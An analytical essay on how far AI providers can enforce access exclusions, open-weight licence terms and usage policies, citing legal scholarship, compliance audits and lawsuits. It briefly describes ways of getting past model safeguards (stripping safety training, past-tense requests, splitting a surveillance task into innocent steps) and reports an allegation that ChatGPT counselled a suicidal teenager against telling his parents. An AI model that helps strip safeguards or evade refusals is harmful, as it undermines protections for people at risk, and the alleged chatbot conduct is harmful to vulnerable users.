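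They tested three of the 17 services in depth. Of 24 model connections, 11 failed a test designed to identify the model from the style of its answers, which suggests customers were getting a different model from the one advertised. Accuracy fell most in medicine. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84 percent of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service, but about 37 percent through the resellers. Four of the 17 services have since closed.

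The exclusion does not necessarily make access more expensive, since many resellers undercut the official price. But their customers get less reliable service and less privacy. Anthropic says that some Chinese developers bought transcripts of users' conversations from resellers. According to *Anthropic veröffentlicht Bericht* (2026), the company also says that Chinese AI companies secretly forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude, including images of military sites. If so, the exclusion did not stop the data from crossing the border.

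These problems matter most to people who need to trust the answers. A researcher, for example, may report results for GPT-5 after unknowingly testing a different model. A developer collecting millions of answers for training is less affected because it can discard the bad ones, so the exclusion may burden ordinary researchers more than the companies it targets.

Large firms are the most likely to comply, because a company that signs contracts in its own name cannot easily hide who owns it. When Anthropic introduced the ownership rule, an executive expected it to cost "low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. That forecast makes sense only if Anthropic thought many customers would leave. But in July 2026, Chang's *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route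 around Claude restrictions* described reports that Ant Group and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, had still been using Claude indirectly. Firms that do leave take their business to other providers, and RTÉ reported in 2025 that the absence of American chatbots had spurred the growth of Chinese ones.

The rule also gives Anthropic a simpler ground for closing an account. A ban on distillation, like other clauses about purpose, requires the company to work out what a customer intends, while the ownership rule only requires it to establish who the customer is. Anthropic can close an account without going to court, so the doubts that Henderson and Lemley raised about enforcing such terms against users matter less. Anthropic also presented the lost revenue as a way to draw attention to the risk and press Washington for stronger export controls. A rule can serve that purpose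 even if the excluded companies ignore it.

A provider can enforce an exclusion almost completely by withdrawing the service from everyone. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off its two newest models, Mythos and Fable, from every foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. The order did not cover Americans, but Anthropic suspended both models for everyone within hours, presumably because it had no quick way to tell which users were American. The models stayed offline for 19 days, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*.

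## Licence terms and government bans on open-weight models

Anthropic could take Mythos and Fable offline within hours because both models ran only on computers it controlled. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control when it publishes the weights. In March 2023, Meta tried to regain control of Llama, its family of language models, by sending takedown requests for unofficial copies. It sent them under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which lets copyright owners ask websites to remove infringing material. The copies kept spreading, people began contesting the requests, and Meta eventually gave up, according to Henderson and Lemley.

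Since a downloaded model can run offline, its developer usually learns of a breach only if the user makes something public. The user can also alter the model to disable its training to refuse dangerous requests. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which removing 3 percent of a model's weights disabled such safeguards. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China reported that a few thousand dollars' worth of computing would strip the safeguards from the newest model from the Chinese developer Zhipu.

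The two committees also warned that a model is hard to trace once someone has adapted it, renamed it and built it into another product. For example, Anysphere built Composer 2, a model in its coding tool Cursor, on a version of the Chinese open-weight model Kimi, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Customers could not guess this from the name Composer 2.

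### What the licences forbid

Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, let people use, change and sell a model as they like. Anyone who passes on a copy has to include the text of the licence and the notice saying who holds the copyright. Other developers write their own licences with further conditions. Henderson and Lemley collected these examples in 2024:

| Terms | What they forbid or require |
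|---|---|
| Llama 2 | No use of the model or its output to improve any other large language model |
| Llama 3.1 | Dropped that ban, but the name of any derived model must begin with "Llama" |
| Llama 3.2 | No removal of safety measures or usage restrictions |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | No use of the model or its output to create or improve another general-purpose generative model |
| Aya Expanse, from Cohere | No generation of synthetic data for commercial purposes |
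| OpenRAIL, a family of "responsible AI" licences | No medical advice or interpretation of medical results, among other uses |

Some licences exclude users by location. Meta's terms for Llama 4, which it released in April 2025, grant no rights to people who live in the European Union or to companies based there, although these people and companies may use products that others build on the model. A company in Milan that downloaded a copy from an unofficial source would break this rule, but Meta would be unlikely to find out unless the company said so publicly.

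Other licences impose extra conditions on large users. The law firm Cooley, in *Unlocking the Weights*, tells companies to expect limits on commercial use and volume as well as branding requirements. The House committees report that some new Chinese licences require certain large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. These conditions are easier to enforce than most, because a company with millions of customers can afford to pay and is much easier to notice than a clinic that uses a model to interpret blood tests on its own computer.

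### Whether anyone owns the weights

If a developer does notice a breach and sues, its case would normally rest on copyright, because a software licence permits copying that the law otherwise forbids. The owner can attach conditions to that permission, and someone who ignores them may be infringing. Henderson and Lemley argue that this does not work for AI models, since there is probably no copyright in the weights or the output.

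In March 2023, the US Copyright Office stated that it would register only work with a human author. It compared a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist, where the customer says what to depict but the artist decides how. If a machine makes those decisions, the work has no author. A user who heavily edits the output may own a copyright in the edited work. The company that made the model has an even weaker claim to the output than the user, and most such companies disclaim ownership of it.

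The weights raise a similar problem. Developers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and the weights are essentially a procedure for turning an input into an output.

One objection is that courts do protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, although people can't read it either. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a mechanical translation of a program that somebody wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights.

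A developer could also argue that the model is a compilation of its training data, which might deserve protection as a whole even if the developer owns none of the parts. But American law protects a compilation only if someone selected or arranged the contents creatively, and taking everything available on the internet doesn't qualify. The argument would also be awkward for developers because the writers and artists suing them say that the models contain copies of their work.

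People wrote the software that runs the model, so copyright probably protects it. That protection gives the developer little control, because users can run the same weights with other software.

This argument is about American law, though Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who reach similar conclusions about weights in Canada and the European Union. No court had ruled on the question when they wrote in 2024.

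### When the user never agreed

Without copyright, a developer can still argue that the user agreed to the terms. American courts accept this argument quite readily. Anyone who downloads Llama from Meta's official page has to click to accept the licence, which is normally enough to form a contract.

Suppose Anna accepts the licence and posts a copy of the model on another website, where Ben finds it. A contract binds only Anna, whereas copyright would bind Ben too. The developer may not have a claim against Anna either, because open-weight licences usually allow people to share the model. Even if she did break the contract, the developer would struggle to prove how much money it had lost.

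People often repost models with the terms changed or missing. Henderson and Lemley found that even Stability AI ran a page where visitors could use Stable Diffusion without seeing any link to its terms.

A claim against Anna also faces the doctrine of pre-emption, under which federal law overrides conflicting state law. Contract law in America is state law. Congress has decided what copyright protects and what everyone may copy, and a state can't give a company the equivalent of a copyright in something that Congress left free. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a contract can do so:

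- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to a copyright, because it binds only those who agree to it. Several other appeals courts follow this decision.
- In *Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit rejected a claim by a website that transcribes song lyrics. The site did not own the lyrics, but its terms forbade others to copy its transcriptions, and it accused Google of doing so. The court ruled that copyright law pre-empted the claim.

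Henderson and Lemley think the second case closely resembles a ban on training rival models. In both, a company that doesn't own a text uses its terms to control who may copy it and for what. They also point to *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), in which William Alsup, a federal judge in California, dismissed claims by X, formerly Twitter, against a firm that had collected public posts. He objected that X was using terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people to create a private copyright system.

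Terms against harmful uses are more likely to be enforceable. A clause that forbids impersonating real people, for instance, protects privacy and reputation, which copyright law is not meant to protect. Henderson and Lemley think narrow, specific clauses of this kind might be enforceable against a user who accepted them. A court that adopted Alsup's reasoning might still reject some.

### Why other laws give little help

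The DMCA also forbids people to break technical locks on copyrighted works. In 2024, the Copyright Office took the view that bypassing a model's safeguards does not violate this part of the law. A developer might argue that its safety training is such a lock, but a person who has downloaded the weights already has access to the whole model. Safety training is also easy to get round, and users have done so by putting a request in the past tense.

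The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, once looked more useful for enforcing licence terms, because many courts applied it to people who had only broken a website's terms. The Supreme Court ended that in 2021 in *Van Buren v. United States*, which held that a person who is allowed to use a computer system breaks this law only by entering a part that is off limits, not by using the system for a forbidden purpose. Someone who removes a filter from a model on their own computer does not break this law, because they have not entered a system that is off limits to them.

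Trade secret law does not protect published weights because they are not secret. Website owners have tried to sue scrapers for interfering with their property, but in California, where many of the cases arise, that claim requires damage to the computer itself.

Developers may also have reasons not to test these arguments in court. Many trained their models on material from websites whose terms forbade it, so winning could strengthen the case against them. Henderson and Lemley suspect that this is why Google has not sued the companies said to have collected videos from YouTube.

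### Why some terms should fail

Henderson and Lemley welcome much of this. A ban on building rival models favours companies that already dominate the market, and Henderson and Lemley find it hypocritical when the firms imposing it claim a right to learn from everyone else's work. They would make such clauses unenforceable even against a user who had clicked to accept them.

Henderson and Lemley worry that clauses against harmful use can burden safety research. Llama 3.2's ban on removing safety measures has no exception for researchers testing how easily others could remove them. These researchers are easy to find because they publish under their own names, and some have said that such terms discourage their work. A criminal who removes the measures at home has little to fear, so the clause mainly burdens people whose work would make the models safer. Other clauses may forbid too much. Henderson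 and Lemley think a blanket ban on medical diagnosis could do harm if it became widespread.

They also doubt that companies would enforce the right terms. A developer gains more from stopping a competitor than from stopping a stranger who makes sexual images of a classmate, so it would probably sue the competitor first.

They would rather have legislatures and courts prohibit the harmful uses. Such a law applies to everyone, including people like Ben who never saw a licence, and a public authority can enforce it whether or not the developer wants it enforced. In the deterrence condition, this raises the penalty $F$ from almost nothing to whatever the legislature chooses. It barely raises the detection probability $p$, because the police can't see what happens on a private computer either. A law against sexual images made without consent works best when someone publishes or sends the image.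 The San Francisco case was possible because the defendants ran websites.

Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that legislation also has limits. The American constitution prevents the government from banning most hate speech, though a private company may forbid it. If licence terms have no legal force, nobody can stop people from using an open-weight model to produce hate speech.

### Who obeys anyway

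A company may follow a term that it expects to defeat in court, because winning is expensive. Let $p$ here be the chance that the developer discovers a breach and sues, $L$ the user's own legal costs, $w$ the chance that the developer wins and $D$ the damages. The expected cost of a breach is

$$p \times (L + w \times D).$$

Henderson and Lemley's argument concerns the developer's chance of winning a lawsuit, but a company that is sued pays legal costs whatever the outcome. Suppose a large company would save 300,000 dollars by using a model in a way the licence forbids. Its product is public, so it estimates a 20 percent chance of being sued. Its legal costs would be 2 million dollars, and the developer would have a 5 percent chance of winning 1 million. The expected cost of breaking the licence is 410,000 dollars, so the company obeys. It would obey even if the developer had no chance of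 winning, because the expected legal costs alone are 400,000 dollars. A small firm that would save 20,000 dollars, with the same legal costs and damages at stake but only a 0.1 percent chance of being sued, has an expected cost of about 2,000 dollars, so it breaks the licence.

These figures are hypothetical, and 20 percent is a high estimate of the chance of a lawsuit. If the large company put the chance below about 15 percent, it would break the rule too. That lower estimate would have been reasonable in 2024, when Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued.

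Some people obey licence terms without weighing the chance of enforcement. Henderson and Lemley cite research by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who found that people feel they should keep to a contract even if the law would not enforce it. They also note that machine-learning researchers tend to take licence terms seriously, and that some call it "stealing" to train a model on another model's output. One news report claimed that a prominent researcher had left Google because it trained on text from OpenAI's GPT-4. Google denied this, and he returned soon afterwards. But many other researchers openly published models and datasets built from such text.

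Evidence that large companies comply is mostly indirect. The law firm Cooley tells its clients that the licence is often the first legal issue to settle, and that they should trace where a model came from if they obtained it through an intermediary. A company that pays for such advice probably follows some of it, but the advice isn't evidence of what the company's programmers download.

### Licence texts that go missing

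The best data on compliance concern permissive licences, which require almost nothing. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined 4,077 models labelled with a permissive licence on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Only 4.2 percent included the full text of that licence, and only 3.2 percent included both the text and a copyright notice. Of 462 models and datasets from 15 of the most followed organisations, including Google, Microsoft and Meta, only seven had both.

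This is weaker evidence than it appears against the idea that companies with legal departments obey. A company that publishes its own model without the licence text has not broken a rule, because the conditions bind the people who copy the model, not its owner. The omission only makes the rule harder for others to follow. For example, 907 of the applications that Jewitt and colleagues traced use all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a popular model published without the full text, and their developers can't pass on a text they didn't receive.

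Jewitt and colleagues therefore checked whether the notice survived when programmers used the few models that did have everything in applications. It survived in 121 of 2,104 cases, or just under 6 percent. Some of the other cases were probably not breaches. The researchers found the applications by searching for code that loads a particular model, and such code may fetch the model from Hugging Face when the application runs. A programmer who shares an application like that has not passed on a copy of the model, so the duty to include the notice may not apply.

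Jewitt and colleagues warn that a user without the proper notices may be infringing copyright, and they cite cases in which courts enforced open-source conditions. But those cases concerned software written by people. If Henderson and Lemley are right that nobody owns the weights, a missing notice is much less risky for the user.

The audit suggests why people follow such rules when nobody enforces them. Across the whole sample, about 60 percent of applications on GitHub had a licence file, compared with fewer than 7 percent of models on Hugging Face, although adding the file takes a minute on either site. Jewitt and colleagues think the difference comes from how the sites work. Programmers on GitHub expect to see a licence file in every project, while Hugging Face prompts users for a label on the model's description page, and most people stop there. This fits Cooter's view that people follow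 a rule when they expect others to, although the two sites also host different kinds of work.

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier audit of 1.6 million models and 140,000 GitHub projects, is more directly relevant to restrictive licences. In 35.5 percent of the cases where a project used a model, the project had a permissive licence that omitted restrictions in the model's licence.

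Audits of this kind depend on what people declare, and they cover only a small part of what is on Hugging Face. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) points out that only 7.1 percent of models there name their training data, and that the developers who do so may be more or less careful than others.

Dropping a restriction when a model is passed on matters more if the restriction is unenforceable. A driver can get a speeding ticket without having seen the sign, but a licence that nobody enforces can influence only people who know what it says. Someone who receives a model inside an application labelled "MIT" has no reason to suspect that the model's developer prohibited medical advice, so the prohibition has no expressive effect on them and cannot appeal to their sense of duty.

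### What governments can check

Another reason governments have started to restrict open-weight models is that many of the best ones are Chinese. American companies use them because they are cheap and perform well. In October 2026, the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese, according to AsiaOne.

The first restrictions applied to government bodies. Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices in February 2025. That April, the US House Select Committee on China proposed barring federal agencies and their contractors from buying Chinese models, after finding that DeepSeek sent users' data to China, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a 'Profound Threat'*.

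A device ban is fairly easy to enforce, since an agency can block an app on the phones it manages. But it mainly addresses DeepSeek's own app and website, which send data to the company. A copy of DeepSeek's weights on an American server need not send anything to China. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service, says it runs Chinese models only through approved American providers. John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee, thinks risks remain even then.

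In April 2026, the House Select Committee on China and the Homeland Security Committee began to investigate how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. They questioned Airbnb, Anysphere and the delivery company DoorDash. Their November 2026 report, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, compares the models to network equipment from Huawei. A House committee warned against that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. Inspectors can find a radio on a mast, but the report's first finding is that much of the use of Chinese models is hard to track.

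One of the report's 12 recommendations is to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Another is an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product.

Such rules are easier to enforce than a licence because the government is the customer. It can refuse to pay until a supplier hands over the list, and can demand the weights and compare them with those of published Chinese models. An exact copy would be obvious, and a retrained one would often still resemble the original because retraining usually changes each weight only slightly. A supplier that lied could lose the contract and future ones. Both $p$ and $F$ are therefore substantial.

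Even so, the government would miss some breaches. Suppose a contractor's programmers use Composer 2 to write software for an agency. The finished program contains no model, so the agency can't tell from it that a descendant of Kimi wrote the code. Comparing weights also wouldn't show that someone had trained a model from scratch on a Chinese model's answers. Suppliers can list only what they know, and Jewitt and colleagues found that fewer than 30 percent of models on Hugging Face are listed with the model they derive from. The government has trouble with its own systems too, as Reuters found in September 2026 when a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

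A ban that applied to everyone would not give the authorities the access that a contract provides. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025, the Decoupling America's AI Capabilities from China Act, would prohibit the import of AI technology developed in China, with up to 20 years in prison for violations. Read literally, it would cover a student who downloads DeepSeek's weights at home. To catch the student, the authorities would have to monitor downloads or search private computers, and they could do little about copies that people already had. They could order American websites to remove the models, which would stop many casual users, but Meta's experience with Llama suggests that copies would remain easy to find.

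By late 2026, the US government was considering milder measures. In July, it reportedly wanted to restrict companies' use of Chinese AI (Cooper, *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI*, 2026). In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). In November, officials were discussing whether to make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. People familiar with the plan told Reuters it was meant to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing.

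That plan relies on disapproval, the term $S$ in the extended condition. It works only if customers care which model answers their questions and companies are truthful about which models they use. Some companies have been open so far. A co-founder of DoorDash, for example, said the company used Kimi for some internal tasks. Under a general ban, executives would stop disclosing this, and investigators would lose one of their easiest sources of information.

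Most large companies would probably obey a general ban, because they have a lot to lose and many employees who could report them. They would pay more for American models or settle for worse ones. The ban would have much less effect on the people the House committees fear most. In September and October 2026, an attacker broke into several South Korean banks with a hacking tool that, according to public reports, ran on a DeepSeek model. A ban on downloading the model would have added little to the penalties the attacker already faced.

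## Usage-policy clauses that providers cannot check

Many clauses in the usage policy of a hosted model depend on facts that the conversation doesn't contain, so the provider can't check them. Some other clauses are easier to enforce than an open-weight licence, because the company behind a hosted model such as ChatGPT or Claude receives every word of the conversation. If someone runs a DeepSeek model at home to break into a bank, the developer sees none of it.

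### What the provider can see

The provider of a hosted model can normally see the conversation, the account's contact and payment details, and the number and timing of its requests. It usually can't tell why the user wants the answer, how old they are, what job they do or what happens to the answer afterwards. If the model runs inside a customer's private or classified system, the provider may not see the conversation either.

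A provider can check a clause if it can see the facts that determine whether someone has broken it. For example, a content filter can enforce most of Anthropic's ban on erotic chats, because such a chat breaks the rule regardless of who takes part or how they use the text. The clauses in the table below are harder to enforce. They come from Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024).

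| What the clause forbids | Whose policy | What the provider might see | What it would also need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitting AI-assisted work without permission or attribution | Anthropic | A request for an essay | Whether the user hands it in, and what the teacher allows |
| Claiming that a person alone made the content, in order to deceive | Google | The content | What the user tells other people about it |
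| Political campaigning or lobbying | OpenAI | A speech about rents | Whether it is for a candidate or a debating club |
| Looking for weaknesses in a computer system without the owner's authorisation | Anthropic | Code and commands | Whether the owner agreed |
| Tracking or monitoring people without their consent | Google | Names, places and dates | Whether those people agreed |
| Offering a tool that gives tailored advice requiring a licence, without a licensed professional's involvement | OpenAI | Questions and answers about a lease | Whether a lawyer is involved |
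| Giving someone personal medical, legal or financial advice that no qualified person has reviewed | Anthropic | A draft of the advice | Whether anyone qualified read it |

Users sometimes supply the missing fact themselves. For example, a student may paste in the whole assignment sheet, including a line that forbids AI. Students who type only the essay question don't reveal the breach, so enforcement here mainly catches careless people, as ICML's hidden check did. The number of requests can also reveal a purpose. An account that produces 40,000 versions of a letter to voters is probably working for a campaign rather than a debating club.

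Other clauses concern things that never pass through the provider's computers. If Claude controls a machine that could injure someone, and no person approves each action, Anthropic requires that a qualified person be able to stop the machine at any time. The machine must also stop or stay in a safe state if the connection fails. Anthropic may be able to see the commands Claude sends to a factory press, but not whether the press has a working stop button.

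### Thirty policies in 2024

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024 and counted 127 different restrictions. Anthropic had 69 of them, OpenAI 46 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates six. Bans on kinds of content were the most common. For example, 26 policies prohibited harassment or abuse, while eight restricted medical advice, seven surveillance and four plagiarism.

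Developers of open-weight models listed 24.5 restrictions on average, compared with 20 for the rest, but the policies varied so much in length that a gap of this size could easily be chance. One plausible explanation Klyman offers is that a developer who can't enforce a policy against individual users loses little by adding to it.

Klyman also found that developers published very little about enforcement. He drew on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere record what AI developers disclose. An earlier post by Klyman with the same title reported that, in the 2023 edition, three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies and two gave users a justification when they did. In the May 2024 edition, ten of 14 developers disclosed some general details of enforcement, eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed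 whether they gave reasons. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its policy. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the two editions covered different numbers of companies and disclosing some general details is an easy standard to meet.

Google has since explained on a help page, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, that it notifies users of confirmed violations, may restrict their accounts after repeated ones and lets them appeal. OpenAI also accepts appeals. But a description of the procedure doesn't show whether the company ever applies a particular clause. Anthropic's count of 11.4 million accounts closed in the first half of 2026 covers every kind of breach, so it doesn't show how many, if any, were closed for unattributed essays.

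The policies did visibly affect safety researchers. To test whether a model will help with something dangerous, a researcher has to ask it for that help, which looks like a breach. Klyman cites a review of seven major developers which found that none had a comprehensive exemption for research. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies not to enforce their policies disproportionately against such work.

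Current usage policies still restrict uninvited safety research. OpenAI prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic prohibits bypassing its safeguards without prior authorisation. Each company can check whether it has authorised someone, but it can't easily tell an uninvited researcher from an attacker.

Enforcement is also harder when customers reach a model through a cloud company, as many do. At the time of Klyman's study, Amazon Web Services distributed models from seven developers. Anthropic's policy agreed with each of the other six on fewer than 60 percent of the 127 restrictions. Amazon would have needed several sets of checks to enforce all seven policies, and Klyman found little evidence that companies in its position had used the available tools to enforce developers' policies.

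### What an uncheckable clause still does

A provider can act on a suspected breach without proving it. Anthropic, for example, may limit or close an account on suspicion alone, so it needs only a clause that prohibits the suspected conduct.

People who know a user can tell the provider about a purpose that the user's chats don't reveal. In April 2026, OpenAI suspended the account of an alleged stalker. His former girlfriend sued the next day, fearing that he would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her, and a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI said that it suspended the account when it was first informed of the situation, but her lawyer, Jay Edelson, said that it had refused to do so for months.

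Providers that act on suspicion also make mistakes, and users can't easily disprove an accusation about their purpose. A novelist who asks how a kidnapper would follow a victim could show the provider a manuscript, but it would be weak evidence because a kidnapper could also write a few chapters.

Usage policies also guide how developers train their models. Klyman quotes OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which describes removing some content that violated its usage policies from the training data and then training the model to refuse certain requests. A refusal applies to everyone, including people who have never read the policy. But a model can base a refusal only on what it is told. If someone asks it to scan a network for weaknesses, it can help everyone, refuse everyone or ask whether the network's owner has agreed. Asking may stop people who are reluctant to lie, but it won't stop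 a determined intruder. Training therefore does least to enforce the clauses that the provider can't check.

Klyman expects the policies to restrain companies more than individuals, because companies worry about legal risk. For example, an insurer that uses Claude to decide claims must have a qualified person review rejections, and must tell the claimant that AI was involved. Anthropic can't see whether the review takes place, but the insurer's employees can, and a rejected claimant's lawyers may obtain the records. Either group can report a breach or use it in a lawsuit, which gives the insurer a reason to comply even if Anthropic never checks.

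Requiring insurers to tell claimants that AI was involved helps to expose missing reviews, because claimants who know this can ask who checked the AI's work. An insurer that skips both the disclosure and the review avoids that question. Anthropic makes the review requirement easier to follow by waiving it in some cases where the decision is wholly favourable, such as paying a claim, so that reviewers can focus on decisions that could hurt someone.

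A usage policy may also protect the provider by shifting blame to the user. Klyman cites Meta's Llama licences, which require users to indemnify Meta against third-party claims arising from their use of the model. He argues that users are often the wrong people to hold responsible. Blaming the user may be reasonable when someone spreads material that encourages self-harm, but not when a vulnerable person asks a chatbot for help harming themselves.

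### Terms of use as a defence in court

OpenAI has since relied on its terms in such a case. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025. In August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that their son had become psychologically dependent on ChatGPT and that it had coached him towards his death.

In November, OpenAI denied that it was to blame, attributing the death to the teenager's misuse or unauthorised, "unforeseeable" or otherwise improper use of the chatbot (Davies, 2025, *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager’s suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot*). It argued that he should not have used the service without parental consent or bypassed its protective measures. In a public statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company added that the parents' complaint had quoted selectively from his chats and that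 the court needed the full picture.

Edelson, who also represents the Raine family, replied that OpenAI had ignored the most damaging facts. Davies reports that he said the company had rushed the model to market without full testing and had twice changed its Model Spec, the document on how its models should behave, to require ChatGPT to engage in discussions of self-harm. He also said ChatGPT had counselled Raine against telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts.

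The two clauses OpenAI cited were not equally easy to check. Without an age check or some contact with his parents, OpenAI had no direct way to know whether they had consented. But it had the conversations about suicide on its own computers. If a provider can read a conversation in which someone is in danger, the user's breach of the terms does little to explain why the provider didn't intervene.

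The terms may even help the plaintiffs. In American product liability law, a manufacturer generally must allow for foreseeable misuse, which is probably why OpenAI called Raine's use "unforeseeable". But a company that forbids using its product for self-harm has evidently foreseen that use, and one that requires teenagers to have a parent's consent expects some teenagers to use it. OpenAI can still argue that it took reasonable precautions and that something else caused the death.

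The early rulings in such cases were procedural. In February 2026, a state court in San Francisco coordinated twelve cases alleging that ChatGPT had caused psychological harm, for instance by reinforcing delusions or endorsing suicidal thoughts (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In April, a federal judge refused to pause a separate wrongful death suit because the state proceedings would not resolve all of its claims (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). Neither ruling decided whether a user's breach of the terms excuses the company.

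The defence is weaker against plaintiffs who never accepted the terms. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate but coordinated suits that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI in October 2026. A state that accuses a company of breaking the law is not a party to the company's agreement with its users.

OpenAI used a different argument against a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. It told the court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This defence depends on what the provider can't see. A provider that reads more conversations to enforce its policy finds more breaches, but it may then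 have more trouble arguing that it didn't know about the ones it missed, which may give it a legal reason to limit its monitoring.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

In early 2026, the US Defense Department wanted a contract with Anthropic that let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The department replied that it had no plans for either, that the law already set the limits and that a supplier should not add its own. Anthropic argued that the law had not kept up with what AI could do with people's data, and that its models were not reliable enough to control weapons alone. Neither side gave way. The department then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company went to court.

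Anthropic's public policy forbids weapons targeting and "battlefield management", but it could not have settled the argument, because Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. The rule that matters for an army is therefore in a contract that outsiders usually can't read. Klyman had already pointed out that such contracts can mislead the public about what a company permits. He also noted that OpenAI had reportedly deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy in January 2024.

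Anthropic would have had trouble verifying that the department was respecting either exception. Suppose an intelligence analyst gives Claude a list of phone locations bought from a data broker and asks which phones visited both of two addresses. To tell whether this is forbidden surveillance, Anthropic would need to know whether the phones' owners are Americans, what legal authority the analyst has and how many other people the agency is tracking. It could estimate how many people are being tracked from the number of records, but only if it could see the traffic. On a classified network, it would depend on what the department chose to show it.

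Whether a weapons use breaks the policy depends on what happens outside the model. Claude might receive an image from a drone and return the position of a vehicle. Its answer would be the same whether an officer then decided to fire or a computer fired immediately.

OpenAI may also be unable to check whether agencies follow its limits on military use. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI refuses to support mass domestic surveillance, or the use of force without "appropriate human judgment" and accountability. It accepts that it may have limited visibility in highly sensitive settings, and thinks government officials, rather than OpenAI, should oversee how agencies use AI. It suggests adding audit logs or software that looks for misuse when a use is risky enough to justify them.

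Logs would help with some of this. OpenAI does not require a person to approve every action, but it wants human judgement to be meaningful, and it warns that reviewers may defer to the system or lack the time to assess its output. A log might show that one officer approved 200 targets in an hour, or one every 18 seconds, which would be strong evidence that the officer was exercising little judgement. But the clause would still be almost as hard to enforce unless someone independent of the officer's unit read the log and was free to report it.

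The two sides fought hard over restrictions that Anthropic could hardly check, though the department would have lost little by signing if it had expected to ignore them safely. One possible explanation is that a clause can restrain a government department even if the supplier sees nothing, because the department has lawyers, inspectors and employees who may object to breaking a written contract. Another is that the department feared Anthropic might cut off its access on a mere suspicion. An ordinary customer who loses an account by mistake can appeal and wait, but an army can't do that in the middle of an operation. The department may also have objected on principle to a company setting limits on a government.

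A refusal built into the model would work on a classified network without sending Anthropic any information. But the analyst with the phone records could leave out where they came from, or divide the job into steps that look innocent, and the model would then have no more information about the purpose than Anthropic has.

### Checking who the user is

Providers can make some clauses checkable by asking for more information before they grant access. OpenAI once did this quite widely. According to the history at the end of its usage policies, it required developers to submit their applications for review and, until October 2022, to wait for approval. In November it stopped requiring them to register applications and said it would monitor for violations instead. Three weeks later it released ChatGPT. A provider can practically review each use in advance when it serves a limited number of developers,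 but hardly when it serves hundreds of millions of people.

Providers have gone back to reviewing a few uses in advance. Under the version of OpenAI's policy that took effect on 20 November 2026, customers need approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement purposes, as do platforms that give other people direct access to OpenAI's models. Anthropic blocks some requests in cybersecurity and the life sciences, but people who do such work can apply for adjusted safeguards.

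In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people ask a model to look for weaknesses in a computer system. Of these, 950 have the owner's permission and 50 are intruders. The provider can't tell them apart, so it has to help all 50 intruders or refuse 950 honest people. It then offers verified access. If 570 of the honest users (60 percent) apply and qualify, and two intruders get through with false papers, the provider still refuses the other 380 honest users. Some of them work alone and have no employer to vouch for them, and others don't want to hand over their documents.

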